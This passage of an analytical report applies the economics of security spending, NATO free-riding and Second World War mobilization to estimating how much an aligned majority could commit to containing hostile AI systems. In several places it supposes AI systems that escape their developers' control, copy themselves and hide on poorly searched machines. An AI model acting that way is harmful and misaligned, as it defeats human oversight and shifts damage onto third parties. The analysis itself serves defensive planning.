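For example, if every dollar reduces a $5 million expected loss by slightly more than a dollar, and $4.9 million removes the risk entirely, the firm should spend the full $4.9 million, or 98% of the expected loss. Yuliy Baryshnikov (2012) later proved that the 37% limit holds whenever each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability of a loss by no greater a percentage than the dollar before it. The example violates this condition because each dollar removes the same amount of expected loss, which is a growing percentage of what remains.

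Containment could easily violate the assumption of diminishing returns too. If hostile systems can copy themselves, removing 90% of them may achieve little because the survivors replace the rest, so most of the benefit would come from removing the last few. A defender that limited its spending to 37% of its expected loss would be applying a rule meant for situations where partial success is worth having.

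The original model also leaves out losses that fall on other people. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou extended it to include these losses. They found that the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the firm by at most 37% of the expected loss to others.

If the breach in the worked case also costs the firm's customers $10 million, the total potential loss is $20 million and the best amount to spend rises to √10 − 1, or $2.16 million. A firm that considers only its own losses still spends $1.24 million, a little over half of that. If the customers stand to lose $90 million, the best amount is $6.07 million, and the firm's unchanged budget is a fifth of it. Ignoring customers' losses is one source of the underspending that the theory of public goods predicts. The gap could be far larger for a company whose AI systems escaped its control, since most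 of the damage would fall on others.

### Spending after a breach

In the Gordon–Loeb model, a breach should change a firm's budget only if the firm learns something from it, for example that it was more vulnerable than it thought. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 49% of organizations that had suffered a breach planned to increase their security investment, down from 63% the year before. These figures cover plans rather than actual spending, and don't include amounts.

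Job advertisements are better evidence because they show whom firms tried to hire. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, by Sarah Bana and colleagues, compares firms' advertisements before and after a breach with those of other firms. After a breach, the probability that a firm advertised a cybersecurity job rose by about two percentage points. On average, breached firms were willing to pay an additional $61,961 a year in wages, including wages for new lawyers and public relations staff. That is very little for a large company, but firms may also have bought software or hired consultants, which job advertisements would not show.

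Some large breaches led to much bigger increases. The American bank JPMorgan Chase expected to spend about $250 million a year on cybersecurity in 2014, when attackers stole contact details for 83 million households and businesses. Its chief executive then said the bank would probably double the budget within five years, and by 2019 it was spending nearly $600 million a year. Spending rose from about 0.26% of revenue to 0.55%. The increase lasted for years, though the bank had been expanding its security before the attack and might have spent some of the extra money anyway.

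A legal settlement can require a company to spend more on security. After the credit bureau Equifax lost the personal data of about 147 million people in 2017, it agreed in a settlement to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years. That is at least $200 million a year, or nearly 6% of its annual revenue, about eight times the average in the IANS survey. T-Mobile, an American mobile network, promised an extra $150 million over two years after a breach in 2021, which is about 0.1% of its revenue each year. Most breaches never lead to a settlement of this kind, and the Equifax total may include technology that the company would have bought anyway.

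At companies that have not had a recent breach, security competes with everything else for money. Of the retail and hospitality CISOs who expected larger budgets in 2026, 37% gave company growth as one of their top three reasons and only 7% gave an incident or breach. This suggests that incidents explain little of the growth in security spending across an industry. The survey does not separate breached companies from the rest, so it does not measure how they respond.

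Budgets also miss some of what defenders give up when they respond to a breach. Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann (2019) studied American hospitals after data breaches and found that patients with suspected heart attacks waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, with delays persisting over the three years they examined. They suggested that new security measures, such as stricter logins, had slowed doctors and nurses down. They could not observe those measures directly, but if their explanation is right, the slower care counts towards the hospitals' mobilization share as output given up for security.

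## Allowing for free-riding among defenders

A company that ignores its customers' losses spends too little on security, and states in an alliance can underspend for much the same reason. Common defence is a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it. A government that buys another squadron of fighters bears the whole cost, while its allies share the protection. Each ally therefore has a reason to free-ride on the rest. The many states and companies in an aligned majority would have the same reason, so the majority's mobilization share could be well below what they would choose if they decided together.

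### Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances

In the 1960s, the larger members of NATO spent a higher percentage of their incomes on defence than the smaller ones, and the alliance kept falling short of its troop targets. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, explained both facts by assuming only that each government pursues its national interest.

In their model, each government takes what its allies supply as given. Free protection works like extra income, because the government can spend some of its defence money on other things. It adds its own forces until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that government. Its allies adjust in turn, until no government wants to change what it supplies.

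Suppose three allies, A, B and C, value a total amount of defence Q at 6·ln Q, 3·ln Q and ln Q, where ln is the natural logarithm, and each unit costs 1. An extra unit is worth about 6/Q to A, 3/Q to B and 1/Q to C, so its value falls as the total grows. On its own, A would buy 6 units, because 6/Q equals the cost of 1 when Q is 6. B would buy 3 and C would buy 1.

If the three formed an alliance and kept these forces, they would have 10 units between them. At that level an extra unit is worth only 0.6 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.1 to C, so all of them want to cut back. C has no reason to contribute once the others supply at least 1 unit, and B has none once the others supply at least 3. A stops cutting when the total falls to 6. In the end A supplies all 6 units, and B and C supply none.

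An extra unit is worth 10/Q to the group as a whole, which equals the unit's cost when Q is 10. The alliance therefore supplies 40% less than its members would jointly choose. If the three members hold 99% of the world's resources and would jointly choose to mobilize 10% of them, free-riding reduces that share to 6%. Against an attacker that commits all of the remaining 1%, the highest break-even cost ratio falls from 9.9 to 5.9.

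With values of this form, the alliance supplies a fraction of the joint optimum equal to the largest member's share of the total benefit. That fraction is 60% in the example, but would be only 10% in an alliance of ten equal members. An alliance with one dominant member therefore comes closer to the joint optimum than one with many similar members.

The example exaggerates free-riding by small allies because it ignores what Olson and Zeckhauser called income effects. The more A has already given up for defence, the less willing it is to give up more, so smaller allies usually pay something, though less than in proportion to their size. If one country is twice as large as another but otherwise identical, an extra unit of shared defence is worth twice as much to the larger country, which will keep buying after the smaller one has stopped.

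Olson and Zeckhauser allowed one exception, for all-out war, when governments may put everything they can spare into defence, whatever their allies supply. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew enormously. Burdens need not be disproportionate in such a war, but total effort still falls short of what would be best for the allies jointly, because each ignores the benefit to the others.

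Forces that also serve a purely national purpose reduce the shortfall. Portugal raised troops to suppress the independence movement in Angola, and those troops may also have strengthened NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that allies who distrust one another may field larger forces, since each wants some protection from the rest.

### How the defenders' efforts combine

Olson and Zeckhauser added up the allies' contributions, but protection does not always depend on the total. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares summed effort with two other rules: weakest-link, where the smallest contribution determines how much protection everyone gets, and best-shot, where the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies all three rules to computer systems and illustrates them with city walls. A wall's strength may depend on the builders'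 total work or on its lowest point, or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

Naval patrols are an example of summed effort, since every additional ship covers more sea. A network shared by several companies is a weakest-link case if an attacker can get into all of it through one company's neglected server. Writing a patch for a software flaw is a best-shot case, because everyone can install the best version and the others add nothing.

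The same three allies have quite different shortfalls under each rule. In the last column, they have equal stakes, so each values defence at 3.33·ln Q.

| How efforts combine | Joint optimum | Acting alone, unequal stakes | Acting alone, equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed effort | 10 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Weakest link | 3.3 | 1 at most | 3.3 at most |
| Best shot | 10 | 6 or 3 | 3.3 |

The joint optimum is lower for a weakest link because all three allies must pay for every unit of protection. If their stakes are equal, they need not fall short of it, since an ally that cuts its contribution reduces its own protection by just as much. If their stakes differ, C decides the outcome, because it will not go above 1 and the others would waste money by exceeding that level. All three could also get stuck at any lower level, because no ally gains by raising its effort alone.

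Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to summed effort, with the keenest member supplying everything. But the example also has a worse outcome, in which B supplies 3 units and A supplies none. To improve on B's 3, A would have to pay for 6 units from scratch, for a gain worth only 4.2.

In laboratory experiments, people free-ride less than the basic theory predicts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants contribute in sequence and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

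Searching for hostile AI systems spread across many owners' machines is closest to a weakest-link problem. If the systems can copy themselves, they can survive in one data centre whose owner doesn't search properly and spread again from there, however thoroughly everyone else searches. The problem is more like summed effort if other owners can disconnect the careless one, or if a small remnant dies out on its own, as it can in Crawley and Tanaka's model. Developing software that recognises a hostile system is a best-shot problem, because one good detector can run everywhere.

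The average mobilization share is then a misleading measure of protection. If the owners of 95% of the world's chips each commit a tenth of their chips to the search and the remaining owners commit none, the average is 9.5%, but hostile systems can still hide on the other 5% of chips. Adding owners can also weaken protection. Varian shows that when costs differ between members, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom precautions are very expensive.

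### Tests on NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 14 NATO members in 1964. They ranked the countries by gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP, and by defence spending as a percentage of GNP. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, and it was statistically significant. The main exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share of GNP on defence, at 7.7%. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73.

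Later researchers repeated the test for other years. Sandler and Shimizu review the older studies and add their own results in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*. Zoroğlu (2025) extends the series to 2022 in *Three Essays on Institutional Design and the Provision of Public Goods*.

| Period | Did larger allies spend a larger share of GDP? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1966 or 1967 | Yes, but less clearly after 1961 | Sandler and Shimizu |
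| 1967 to 1999 | No, except in 1973 | Sandler and Shimizu |
| 1999 to 2009 | Almost no evidence | Sandler and Shimizu; Zoroğlu |
| 2010 | Disputed | Yes: Sandler and Shimizu; no: Zoroğlu |
| 2011 to 2015 | Weakly, in four of the five years | Zoroğlu |
| 2016 to 2022 | No | Zoroğlu |

The pattern weakened around the time NATO changed its strategy. Until 1967 the alliance relied on the threat of massive American nuclear retaliation, which protected all members at once. Under the new doctrine of flexible response, it planned to meet an attack with proportionate force, including conventional troops. Those troops protect the country they are stationed in more than they protect distant allies, so each member had more reason to pay for its own forces.

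The weak results for 2011 to 2015 deserve caution. Three of Zoroğlu's four positive years are significant only at the 10% level, and thirty independent yearly tests would produce about three such results by chance. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023), in *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia*, found no support for an effect of economic size between 2009 and 2019, but they did find that countries with exposed borders spent more.

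These rankings can show that large allies pay disproportionately, but not that the alliance as a whole spends too little, because every member could commit the same percentage of GDP and still spend far less than would be best for them all together. Because a country's stake also depends on more than the size of its economy, researchers compare each ally's share of NATO's total spending with its share of the benefits, which they approximate by averaging its shares of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders. According to Sandler and Shimizu, the two shares matched reasonably well in most of the years tested between 1965 and 2002, but not from 2003 to 2010. The three components are weighted equally by convention, and different weights could change the result.

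A more direct method is to test whether a country spends less when its allies spend more. In *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis examined 27 members up to 2021. They related each country's military spending to its own spending the year before and to its allies' spending, giving nearby allies more weight, and adjusted for GDP, population and trends over time. The results suggest that if all of a country's allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, the country will reduce its own by a total of 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years. The immediate reduction is only 0.016% in the data for 1975 to 2021.

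This is much weaker than the response in the worked example, where small allies cut their spending unit for unit. If a country's allies together spend fifty times as much as it does, a 1% rise in their spending equals half of the country's budget, yet the country cuts its budget by only about 0.3%. For a contest that lasts months, the relevant effect is the immediate one, which is close to zero. However, the method adjusts for lasting differences between countries, so it would miss an ally that has always free-ridden to the same degree.

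Some kinds of military spending are easier to leave to allies than others. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, used data from 1991 to 2022 and found that NATO members free-rode most on equipment and least on infrastructure, where one ally's spending can rarely replace another's. Free-riding on equipment fell after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Kim and Sandler (2024), in *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, added foreign aid and United Nations peacekeeping to military spending, and Zoroğlu reports that they still found free-riding.

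The data in these studies end in 2022 at the latest, so they cover at most the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Poland now spends a larger share of its GDP on defense than the United States does, which does not fit the idea that small allies leave defense to the largest. But these later figures have not gone through the same statistical tests, and Poland's closeness to the war would explain its spending whether or not other allies free-ride.

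NATO budgets already reflect free-riding among states, because governments set them knowing that they had allies. An analyst who takes a mobilization share from those budgets should therefore not reduce it again for that reason. The share may still need to be reduced for free-riding among the owners of AI chips. A state can tax its citizens to prevent them from free-riding on one another, but no one can tax chip owners on behalf of an aligned majority unless governments step in.

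### Other explanations for low spending

Low peacetime spending is not in itself evidence of free-riding. An article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that a NATO member is spending an appropriate amount if it spends 1% of GDP because it does not feel threatened by Russia. Such a country would spend just as little without allies.

Successful deterrence can also keep budgets low. In Varian's model of a defender and an attacker, each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. An observer who saw a modest budget and no attacks might wrongly conclude that the budget was unnecessary or that someone else was paying.

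A government may prefer to invest the money and arm later. At a real return of 3% a year, money invested for ten years buys about a third more defence, provided the danger doesn't arrive sooner. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that defence spending and investment together took up a remarkably constant share of national income, which suggests that one tends to displace the other. Arming later depends on having enough warning to convert factories and train people.

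Voters may also give too little weight to dangers they have not seen. If so, a government that spends what voters will support would underspend on security even if it had no allies. It would also raise its budget suddenly after a shock, even if experts learned nothing new from it.

Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, proposes a more specific explanation for Europe. During the Cold War, European states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons as part of a bargain with the United States. On this account, what looks like free-riding is what they received in return.

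Each explanation makes some predictions that free-riding does not.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over free-riding |
|---|---|
| The threat is unlikely | Similar countries without allies spend just as little, and budgets follow changes in the assessed threat |
| Deterrence already works | Budgets follow the enemy's strength, and cuts lead to more provocations |
| Growth is a better investment | Money saved on defence goes into investment, and the state keeps plans for rapid conversion |
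| Voters discount unseen risks | Budgets jump after visible shocks even when expert assessments have barely changed |
| Allies struck a bargain | Allies raise spending or seek nuclear weapons if the protector breaks its side |

Evidence for free-riding would be that a country spends less when its allies spend more and the threat stays the same, or spends more when a protector becomes less reliable. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis come closest to testing the first. The effect they found survived when they accounted for Russian military spending and distance from Russia, which makes it harder to attribute to a changing threat.

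Countries outside the alliance may also free-ride, so their low military spending is not clear evidence that the threat is unlikely. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that a country sheltered by an alliance's members may be protected without joining, and so have good reason not to join. Switzerland is outside NATO and has a very low military burden, but NATO members surround almost all of it, so its low spending is consistent with either explanation.

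The invasion of 2022 was a better test. According to the Atlantic Council article, conditions that year were ideal for free-riding. The United States had spent $766 billion on defence in 2021, more than twice as much as all the other members together, and its president had repeatedly promised to defend them. European governments still increased their spending. This suggests that perceived danger can outweigh the incentive to free-ride, although it does not show that Europe reached the joint optimum.

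It is harder to tell whether governments had judged the danger correctly before the invasion or voters had discounted it. George and Sandler found little sign that NATO members responded to increases in Russian military spending, except that the allies nearest to Russia spent somewhat more after 2014. A government that set its budget by carefully assessing the threat would probably have responded more. The finding is therefore slight evidence that voters overlook risks they cannot see, and a threat from hidden AI systems would be even less visible than a growing army.

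### Remedies and their record

Olson and Zeckhauser's own remedy was for allies to share the cost of additional defence in proportion to how much each benefits from it. In the worked example, A continues to pay for the first 6 units, and the three split the cost of the next 4 in the ratio 6:3:1. A pays an extra 2.4, B pays 1.2 and C pays 0.4. All three are better off, because the additional protection is worth 3.1 to A, 1.5 to B and 0.5 to C. If they split the cost of all 10 units in the same ratio, B and C would be worse off than when they paid nothing, and would have reason to refuse. The remedy is difficult in practice because every ally gains by understating how much it values defence.

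NATO has mostly relied on pledges. According to EconPol, a European research network, only three members spent more than 2% of GDP on defence in 2014, when the alliance promised to move towards that level within a decade. Eight of 29 had reached it by 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Russian invasion of Ukraine ‘galvanizing force’ behind NATO spending ramp-up* (2024) reported that NATO expected 23 of 31 members to reach it in 2024. Five more members met the target in the first seven years and about fifteen in the next three, so the invasion probably raised spending more than the pledge did. The pledge may still have helped by giving alarmed governments an agreed target.

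Public criticism has a worse record. Zoroğlu cites Becker and colleagues (2024), who found that American presidents' criticism of allies was largely ineffective and sometimes coincided with lower spending. A pledge about total spending also leaves allies free to neglect whatever they expect someone else to provide. Zoroğlu cites Feldman and Shipton (2024), who found that after 2014 other members moved money away from their navies because they trusted the United States to keep the sea lanes open.

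Regulation makes security an obligation instead of relying on defenders' promises. It suits cases where everyone's security depends on the weakest defender, because it can set a minimum for all of them. Most organizations in the European cybersecurity survey named compliance as the main driver of their security spending, but the median share of IT budgets spent on security did not rise between the last two surveys. Regulation therefore seems to influence why companies spend, though there is less evidence that it makes them spend more. It also applies only as far as a government's authority extends, and the weakest defender may be a careless owner in another country.

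Liability makes a party pay for the harm it causes others. Under summed effort, Varian shows that it is enough to make the party that can prevent a failure most cheaply pay for everyone else's losses. When security depends on the weakest link, he finds that strict liability, which applies however careful a party was, generally fails. Everyone needs to take precautions in this case, but a party that expects full compensation has no reason to. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay.

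In the weakest-link example, the court would set the standard at 3.3. If C did less, it would have to cover A's and B's losses as well as its own. That liability would make each extra unit worth 10/Q to C instead of 1/Q, so C would meet the standard. This result is theoretical, and a real court would have to establish whose machines the hostile systems had used, and the owner would need enough money to pay. The Equifax settlement committed the company to heavy security spending, but only after the breach.

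NATO has relied on a dominant payer longer than on any other remedy. This secures a substantial minimum of 6 units, which A supplies whatever the others do, but leaves the gap between 6 and 10. A threat by A to withdraw can widen that gap. If A could convincingly commit to supplying nothing, B would supply 3, and A would be better off because it would have half the protection without supplying any of it. Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that the United States could make such a threat believable during the Cold War, because the Soviet Union might have taken advantage before the allies could respond.

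When protection depends on the weakest link, a dominant payer has to spend money on other members' defences as well as its own. If A pays to raise C's effort from 1 unit to 3, B will match that level at its own expense, and protection rises from 1 to 3, close to the joint optimum of 3.3. A spends 4 more and gains protection worth 6.6 to it. Even if C responds by paying nothing, A still gains more than it spends. A large owner of AI chips could likewise pay for searches of its smaller competitors' data centres, provided they let it in.

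## Finding the upper limit from wartime economies

The Second World War, an all-out war of the kind Olson and Zeckhauser treated as an exception, shows how much of their income states can commit to defence. In *The economics of World War II*, Harrison (1998) compared the military spending of six great powers as a percentage of national income.

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
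|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | no figure | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | no figure |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | no figure |

Harrison thinks Germany probably reached about 75% in 1944. The German and Japanese economies both collapsed soon after their peaks, so a defender could not plan on spending that much. Britain spent 52% to 55% for four years without collapsing, and the Soviet Union spent 53% to 61% for three.

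A defender that commits a share of this size can withstand a very unfavourable cost ratio. If an attacker has 1% of all resources and commits all of them, a defender that commits 55% of its own breaks even at a cost ratio of about 54. If the attacker has 5%, the break-even ratio is about 10.

### Prices and rival estimates

The Soviet row uses 1937 prices, while the other rows use each year's own prices. The choice affects the measured share when the price of weapons changes relative to the price of civilian goods. Suppose an economy makes 60 units of weapons and 40 of food, each priced at 1 before the war. At prewar prices, weapons make up 60% of output. If mass production then halves the price of weapons while shortages double the price of food, the same weapons are worth 30 and the same food 80, so weapons make up 27% of output at current prices.

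Soviet prices moved in this direction, so a share at current prices would greatly understate how much civilian output the country gave up. For Germany and the United States, the two methods give similar results. The American share in 1944 was 42% at current prices and 45% at 1958 prices. Nobody has a constant-price series for Japan or Italy, so Japan's 76% could be too high or too low.

A column on the economics website VoxEU puts American defence spending at just over 37% of GDP in 1945. Harrison uses GNP, but this was almost identical to GDP for the United States at that time. His figures more likely differ because they come from national accounts for calendar years, while the column uses federal budget figures, which then ran from July to June. The column also gives two figures for 1940, 1.4% and 1.7%, so it evidently draws on more than one series. An analyst who needs a single number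 for the American peak could use 40%, give or take a few points.

### Who used the resources and who paid for them

A poor choice of denominator can distort comparisons between countries much more than this. One older study concluded that Britain had committed 64% of its income to the war by 1942, while the United States never went above 42%. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, traced much of the gap to the use of different denominators. The British percentage used net national product, excluding both wear and tear on buildings and machines and indirect taxes. The American percentage used GNP, which includes both items. Together they came to more than a fifth of GNP in wartime America.

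Aid between allies caused a second error. Under the Lend-Lease programme, the United States supplied its allies with weapons, food and other goods. The American government counted the military goods it gave away as its own war spending, and the recipients counted them again. Harrison therefore calculated two shares for each country. The use share covers everything that went into a country's own war effort, whoever supplied it. The finance share covers what the country supplied from its own output, including goods it gave to allies.

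| Country, 1943 | Use share (% of net national income) | Finance share (% of net national income) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 | 53 |
| Britain | 57 | 47 |
| Soviet Union | 76 | 58 |
| Germany | 76 | 60 |

The percentages are mostly higher than in the first table because net income is a smaller denominator. The Soviet figures also rest on older estimates that Harrison later replaced. Relative to national income, British forces used more than American forces did, but Americans gave up more than the British did.

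The finance share is the closer match for the mobilization share and the safer guide to the upper limit for an aligned majority. Britain could draw on the United States, and Germany took resources worth about a sixth of its national income from the countries it occupied. A majority that already held 99% of the world's resources could get very little from outside.

Economic growth eased the burden for some countries. American national income rose by about half in real terms between the outbreak of war and the peak of the country's war effort, which covered roughly two thirds of the increase in war spending. In Britain, growth covered just over half of the increase. Both countries had started with unemployed workers and idle factories. The Soviet Union was already at full employment and then lost territory to the German invasion, so its war effort came out of a shrinking national income.

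Even in the United States, economic growth did not cover all of the war spending. According to VoxEU, one estimate is that each extra dollar of war spending displaced about 40 cents of private activity. Factories stopped making cars, and the government rationed meat, petrol and shoes. Official figures show no change in consumption per person between 1941 and 1944. But after correction for lower quality and unavailable goods, consumption was lower throughout the war than in 1940, when the country was still recovering from the Depression. A defender whose chips were already in use would have less spare capacity than the United States had in 1940, so committing the same percentage of its resources to security would displace more of its other work.

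### People in the forces and in war work

Counting workers gives different results from counting money. These are Harrison's 1988 estimates for 1943, as percentages of the working population. "War industry" means branches such as armaments, shipbuilding, engineering and chemicals.

| Country | Armed forces | War industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| Britain | 22 | 23 | 45 |
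| Soviet Union | 23 | 31 | 54 |
| Germany | 23 | 14 | 38 |

The American total was only 35%, although the country was devoting more than half of its net income to the war. Harrison attributes part of the difference to productivity, since American arms factories needed fewer workers for the same output. The total later rose to 40%, with 18% of the labour force in the military and 22% in munitions work during the last year of the war, according to VoxEU.

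Military spending also understates what soldiers gave up. VoxEU reports that American servicemen typically received about two thirds of what an unskilled worker earned at home, counting both cash and payment in kind.

Germany's figures are the strangest, because its military spending rose enormously between 1939 and 1943 while the share of workers in war industry stayed at 14%. Many workers switched from civilian to military products within the same branches of industry, which these figures do not show. Germany also spent unusually heavily on soldiers compared with weapons. In 1942 it spent 0.9 marks on munitions for every mark of military pay, while the Soviet Union spent 2.6 roubles for every rouble of pay. By 1944, Germany also held millions of prisoners of war and forced labourers from occupied countries, whose work does not appear in the figures for resources taken from abroad.

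### What set the ceiling

An economy has to feed, clothe and house its people before it can spare anything for war, and in a poor country this takes most of what people produce. Poor countries also had trouble obtaining the rest. *Economics of the World Wars* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2008) attributes this to peasant farming. Before 1914, many observers expected Russia to do well in a long war because most Russians grew their own food, and Britain to starve because it imported so much.

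The Russian army took young men and horses from the farms, and factories switched to supplying the army. Peasants had sold grain mainly to buy manufactured goods, so when those goods ran short, they kept the grain. Food prices rose in the towns. The government tried to buy grain at low fixed prices, and the peasants sold even less. Townspeople went hungry while there was still enough food in the country. British and American farmers, by contrast, received higher prices and grew more.

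The Soviet Union was an exception to this reasoning. It did not break down in 1942, although it was the poorest of the six powers and its output had fallen by about a third in two years. Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms, which gave the state control of the harvest. Soldiers and war workers ate first, and peasants got what remained. The Soviet upper limit was high because the government could push civilian consumption lower than other governments could. An alliance of democracies and private companies would not have that option, so Britain's 55% is a better upper limit for it than the Soviet Union's 61%.

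Italy reached a much lower limit because the Allied blockade cut off the imported fuel and materials it depended on. Its share peaked at 23% in 1941 and had slipped to 21% by 1943, when the fighting reached Italian soil. Japan also depended on imports, and its share jumped to 76% in 1944 as its economy was running out of supplies. Britain relied on imports too, but Allied navies kept the sea routes open and North America kept sending goods.

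Conquest was a poor substitute for trade. Harrison reports that Germany extracted between 30% and 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but far less from the farming regions of eastern Europe, which it had invaded partly for their food. France supplied Germany with as much food as all of the occupied Soviet Union did.

Governments also needed the administrative means to collect half of national income. The United States increased the number of households paying income tax sixfold, raised the average rate on the highest incomes to 90%, and still ran a deficit of 27.5% of GDP in 1943. Broadberry and Harrison doubt that any state could have mobilized on this scale before 1914. Too many people had to work the land, and officials lacked the literate population, typewriters and duplicating machines to help them count and tax everyone else.

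Detailed planning seems to have mattered less than historians once believed. Soviet administration was in disarray during the fastest part of its mobilization, while Japan's highly centralized economy achieved little until 1944. Harrison argues that success depended on keeping food, fuel and materials moving between industries under extreme strain.

### When more spending produces less defence

A defender can also mobilize too much. In 1917 the German interior minister, Karl Helfferich, complained that the army's production programme had filled the country with factories that lacked the coal and workers to run. He thought Germany would have been producing more munitions without the programme. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) compares his complaint with a warning by American officers in March 1942 that the United States would soon have tanks without guns and aircraft without bombsights.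 By mid-1942, the American government had issued war contracts worth more than the country's entire output in 1941. The United States was rich enough to absorb the waste, but in Germany such waste contributed to economic collapse.

Britain ran short of people. Harrison estimates that it could sustain its effort if each soldier had about one worker in the defence industries and two in the civilian economy supporting him. That ratio allows at most half of the workforce to fight or make weapons, and Britain reached 45% in 1943. Winston Churchill had already limited the army to two million soldiers in March 1941, because a larger army would have lacked weapons, or the workers making them would have lacked necessities.

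The Soviet Union probably went past its limit. In 1942 it put 66% of its net income into the war, not counting foreign aid, the highest such share in Harrison's 1988 estimates. He thinks it could not have kept this up for more than a year. The share fell to 58% in 1943 as output recovered and more aid arrived, and the war effort became easier to sustain.

Military output can grow much faster than military spending. Between 1941 and 1943, Germany's military spending rose by about 40% in real terms, on Harrison's later figures, while its munitions production more than doubled, partly because German industry began to replace craft methods with mass production. The military burden had already reached 52% in 1941, so Germany had not kept its civilian economy comfortable until late in the war, as historians used to think. Any slack was inside the arms industry, which was using labour and materials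 wastefully.

Some of these limits would apply less to computing power, since chips do not need food and software can be copied at almost no cost. Missing components would still be a problem. If a defender assigned half of its chips to searching for hostile AI systems before it had a reliable way to recognise them, most of those chips would be as useless as a tank without a gun. Hospitals, banks and power companies also need computing to operate, so some must be kept for civilian use, though no wartime figure shows how much.

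### Why some countries mobilized more

Harrison (2004) tests what determined how much more a country could commit at the start of a war. The measure is the rise in the share of national income going to the military, or to the whole government in most of the First World War cases, from the year before the fighting to its first full year. The sample has fourteen observations, eight from the First World War and six from the Second, but covers only ten countries because several appear twice.

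Harrison's preferred equation is

rise in share = −2.10 + 0.279 × ln(income per head) − 0.177 × O + 0.316 × C − 0.027 × W

Income per head is the prewar figure in 1990 dollars. O is 1 for countries separated from the main fighting by an ocean, C is 1 for the Soviet Union, and W is 1 for the Second World War. The result is a fraction, so 0.10 means ten percentage points.

Doubling income per head adds about 19 points to the rise, distance across an ocean subtracts 18, and the Soviet command system adds 32. For Britain, with an income of $5,983 per head in 1938, the equation gives a rise of about 30 points, and the actual rise in 1940 was 29. For Japan, with $2,356, it gives 4 points, and the actual rise in 1942 was 6. The Soviet Union was poorer still. Without the term for the command system, the equation gives it a rise of 1 point, but the actual rise was 33.

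These variables account for 82% of the variation, or about 73% after the usual adjustment for using four variables with only fourteen observations. The Soviet term applies to a single observation, so it fits that observation perfectly whatever the real reason for Soviet success. When Harrison left it out, the explained variation fell to 43% and the effect of income was no longer statistically significant. The result is best taken as a pattern among market economies, with the Soviet Union as an exception that needs its own explanation.

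The equation also describes only the first year's rise, not the peak, and Japan's peak was far higher than its slow start would suggest. The numbers of soldiers fit the same pattern, however. In both wars, richer countries put a larger proportion of their people into the armed forces than poorer ones at a similar distance from the fighting.

Rich countries made these increases despite tending to spend a smaller share of their income on defence in peacetime. The United States went from 1% to 42% in four years. Harrison found that prewar plans and preparations had little identifiable influence on what countries eventually supplied, compared with the influence of their size and wealth. The low peacetime defence spending of today's rich democracies is therefore weak evidence of how much they could commit if they had to, though it may be better evidence of how much they would have ready on the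 first day of a war.

### When the share decides the outcome

Countries that devoted a larger share of GDP to the war often had a smaller total war effort. Multiplying each country's share by its GDP gives a rough measure of total effort, shown below in billions of dollars at 1990 prices.

| Country and year | GDP | Share committed | War effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1944 | 189 | 76% | 144 |
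| United States, 1944 | 1,499 | 42–45% | 630–675 |
| Germany, 1942 | 417 | 63% | 263 |
| Soviet Union, 1942 | 274 | 61% | 167 |

The American effort in 1944 was over four times the Japanese one. The Japanese calculation applies a share at current prices to GDP at constant prices, which can introduce errors, but no plausible error would change the result, because even Japan's entire output was less than a third of the American effort. At a cost ratio of 1, the American break-even share against Japan alone was just under 10%.

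The United States was also fighting Germany, and the Allies needed more than one unit of effort to offset each unit of German or Japanese effort. Harrison judges that German and Japanese forces would have won with equal numbers, so the western Allies built up a three-to-one advantage before their main offensives. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had helped run American war production, estimated the value of the munitions on each side. In the west, the Allies had well over $100 billion for use against Germany and Italy, which had about $40 billion, a ratio of at least 2.5. On the eastern front, the Soviet Union had about $60 billion, compared with just over $50 billion for its opponents, a ratio of less than 1.2.

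These ratios are some evidence about the cost ratio in a conventional war, though the Allies may have used more than they needed. They also come from campaigns in which the Allies were mostly attacking by the end. None of these campaigns involved an enemy that could hide among the defender's own machines.

The Soviet Union had no comparable margin. Its economy was about the size of Germany's before the war but only two thirds as large by 1942. Harrison argues that Germany would have won if it had mobilized 60% of its output and the Soviet Union only 30%. At 30%, the Soviet effort in 1942 would have been 82 instead of 167, compared with Germany's 263.

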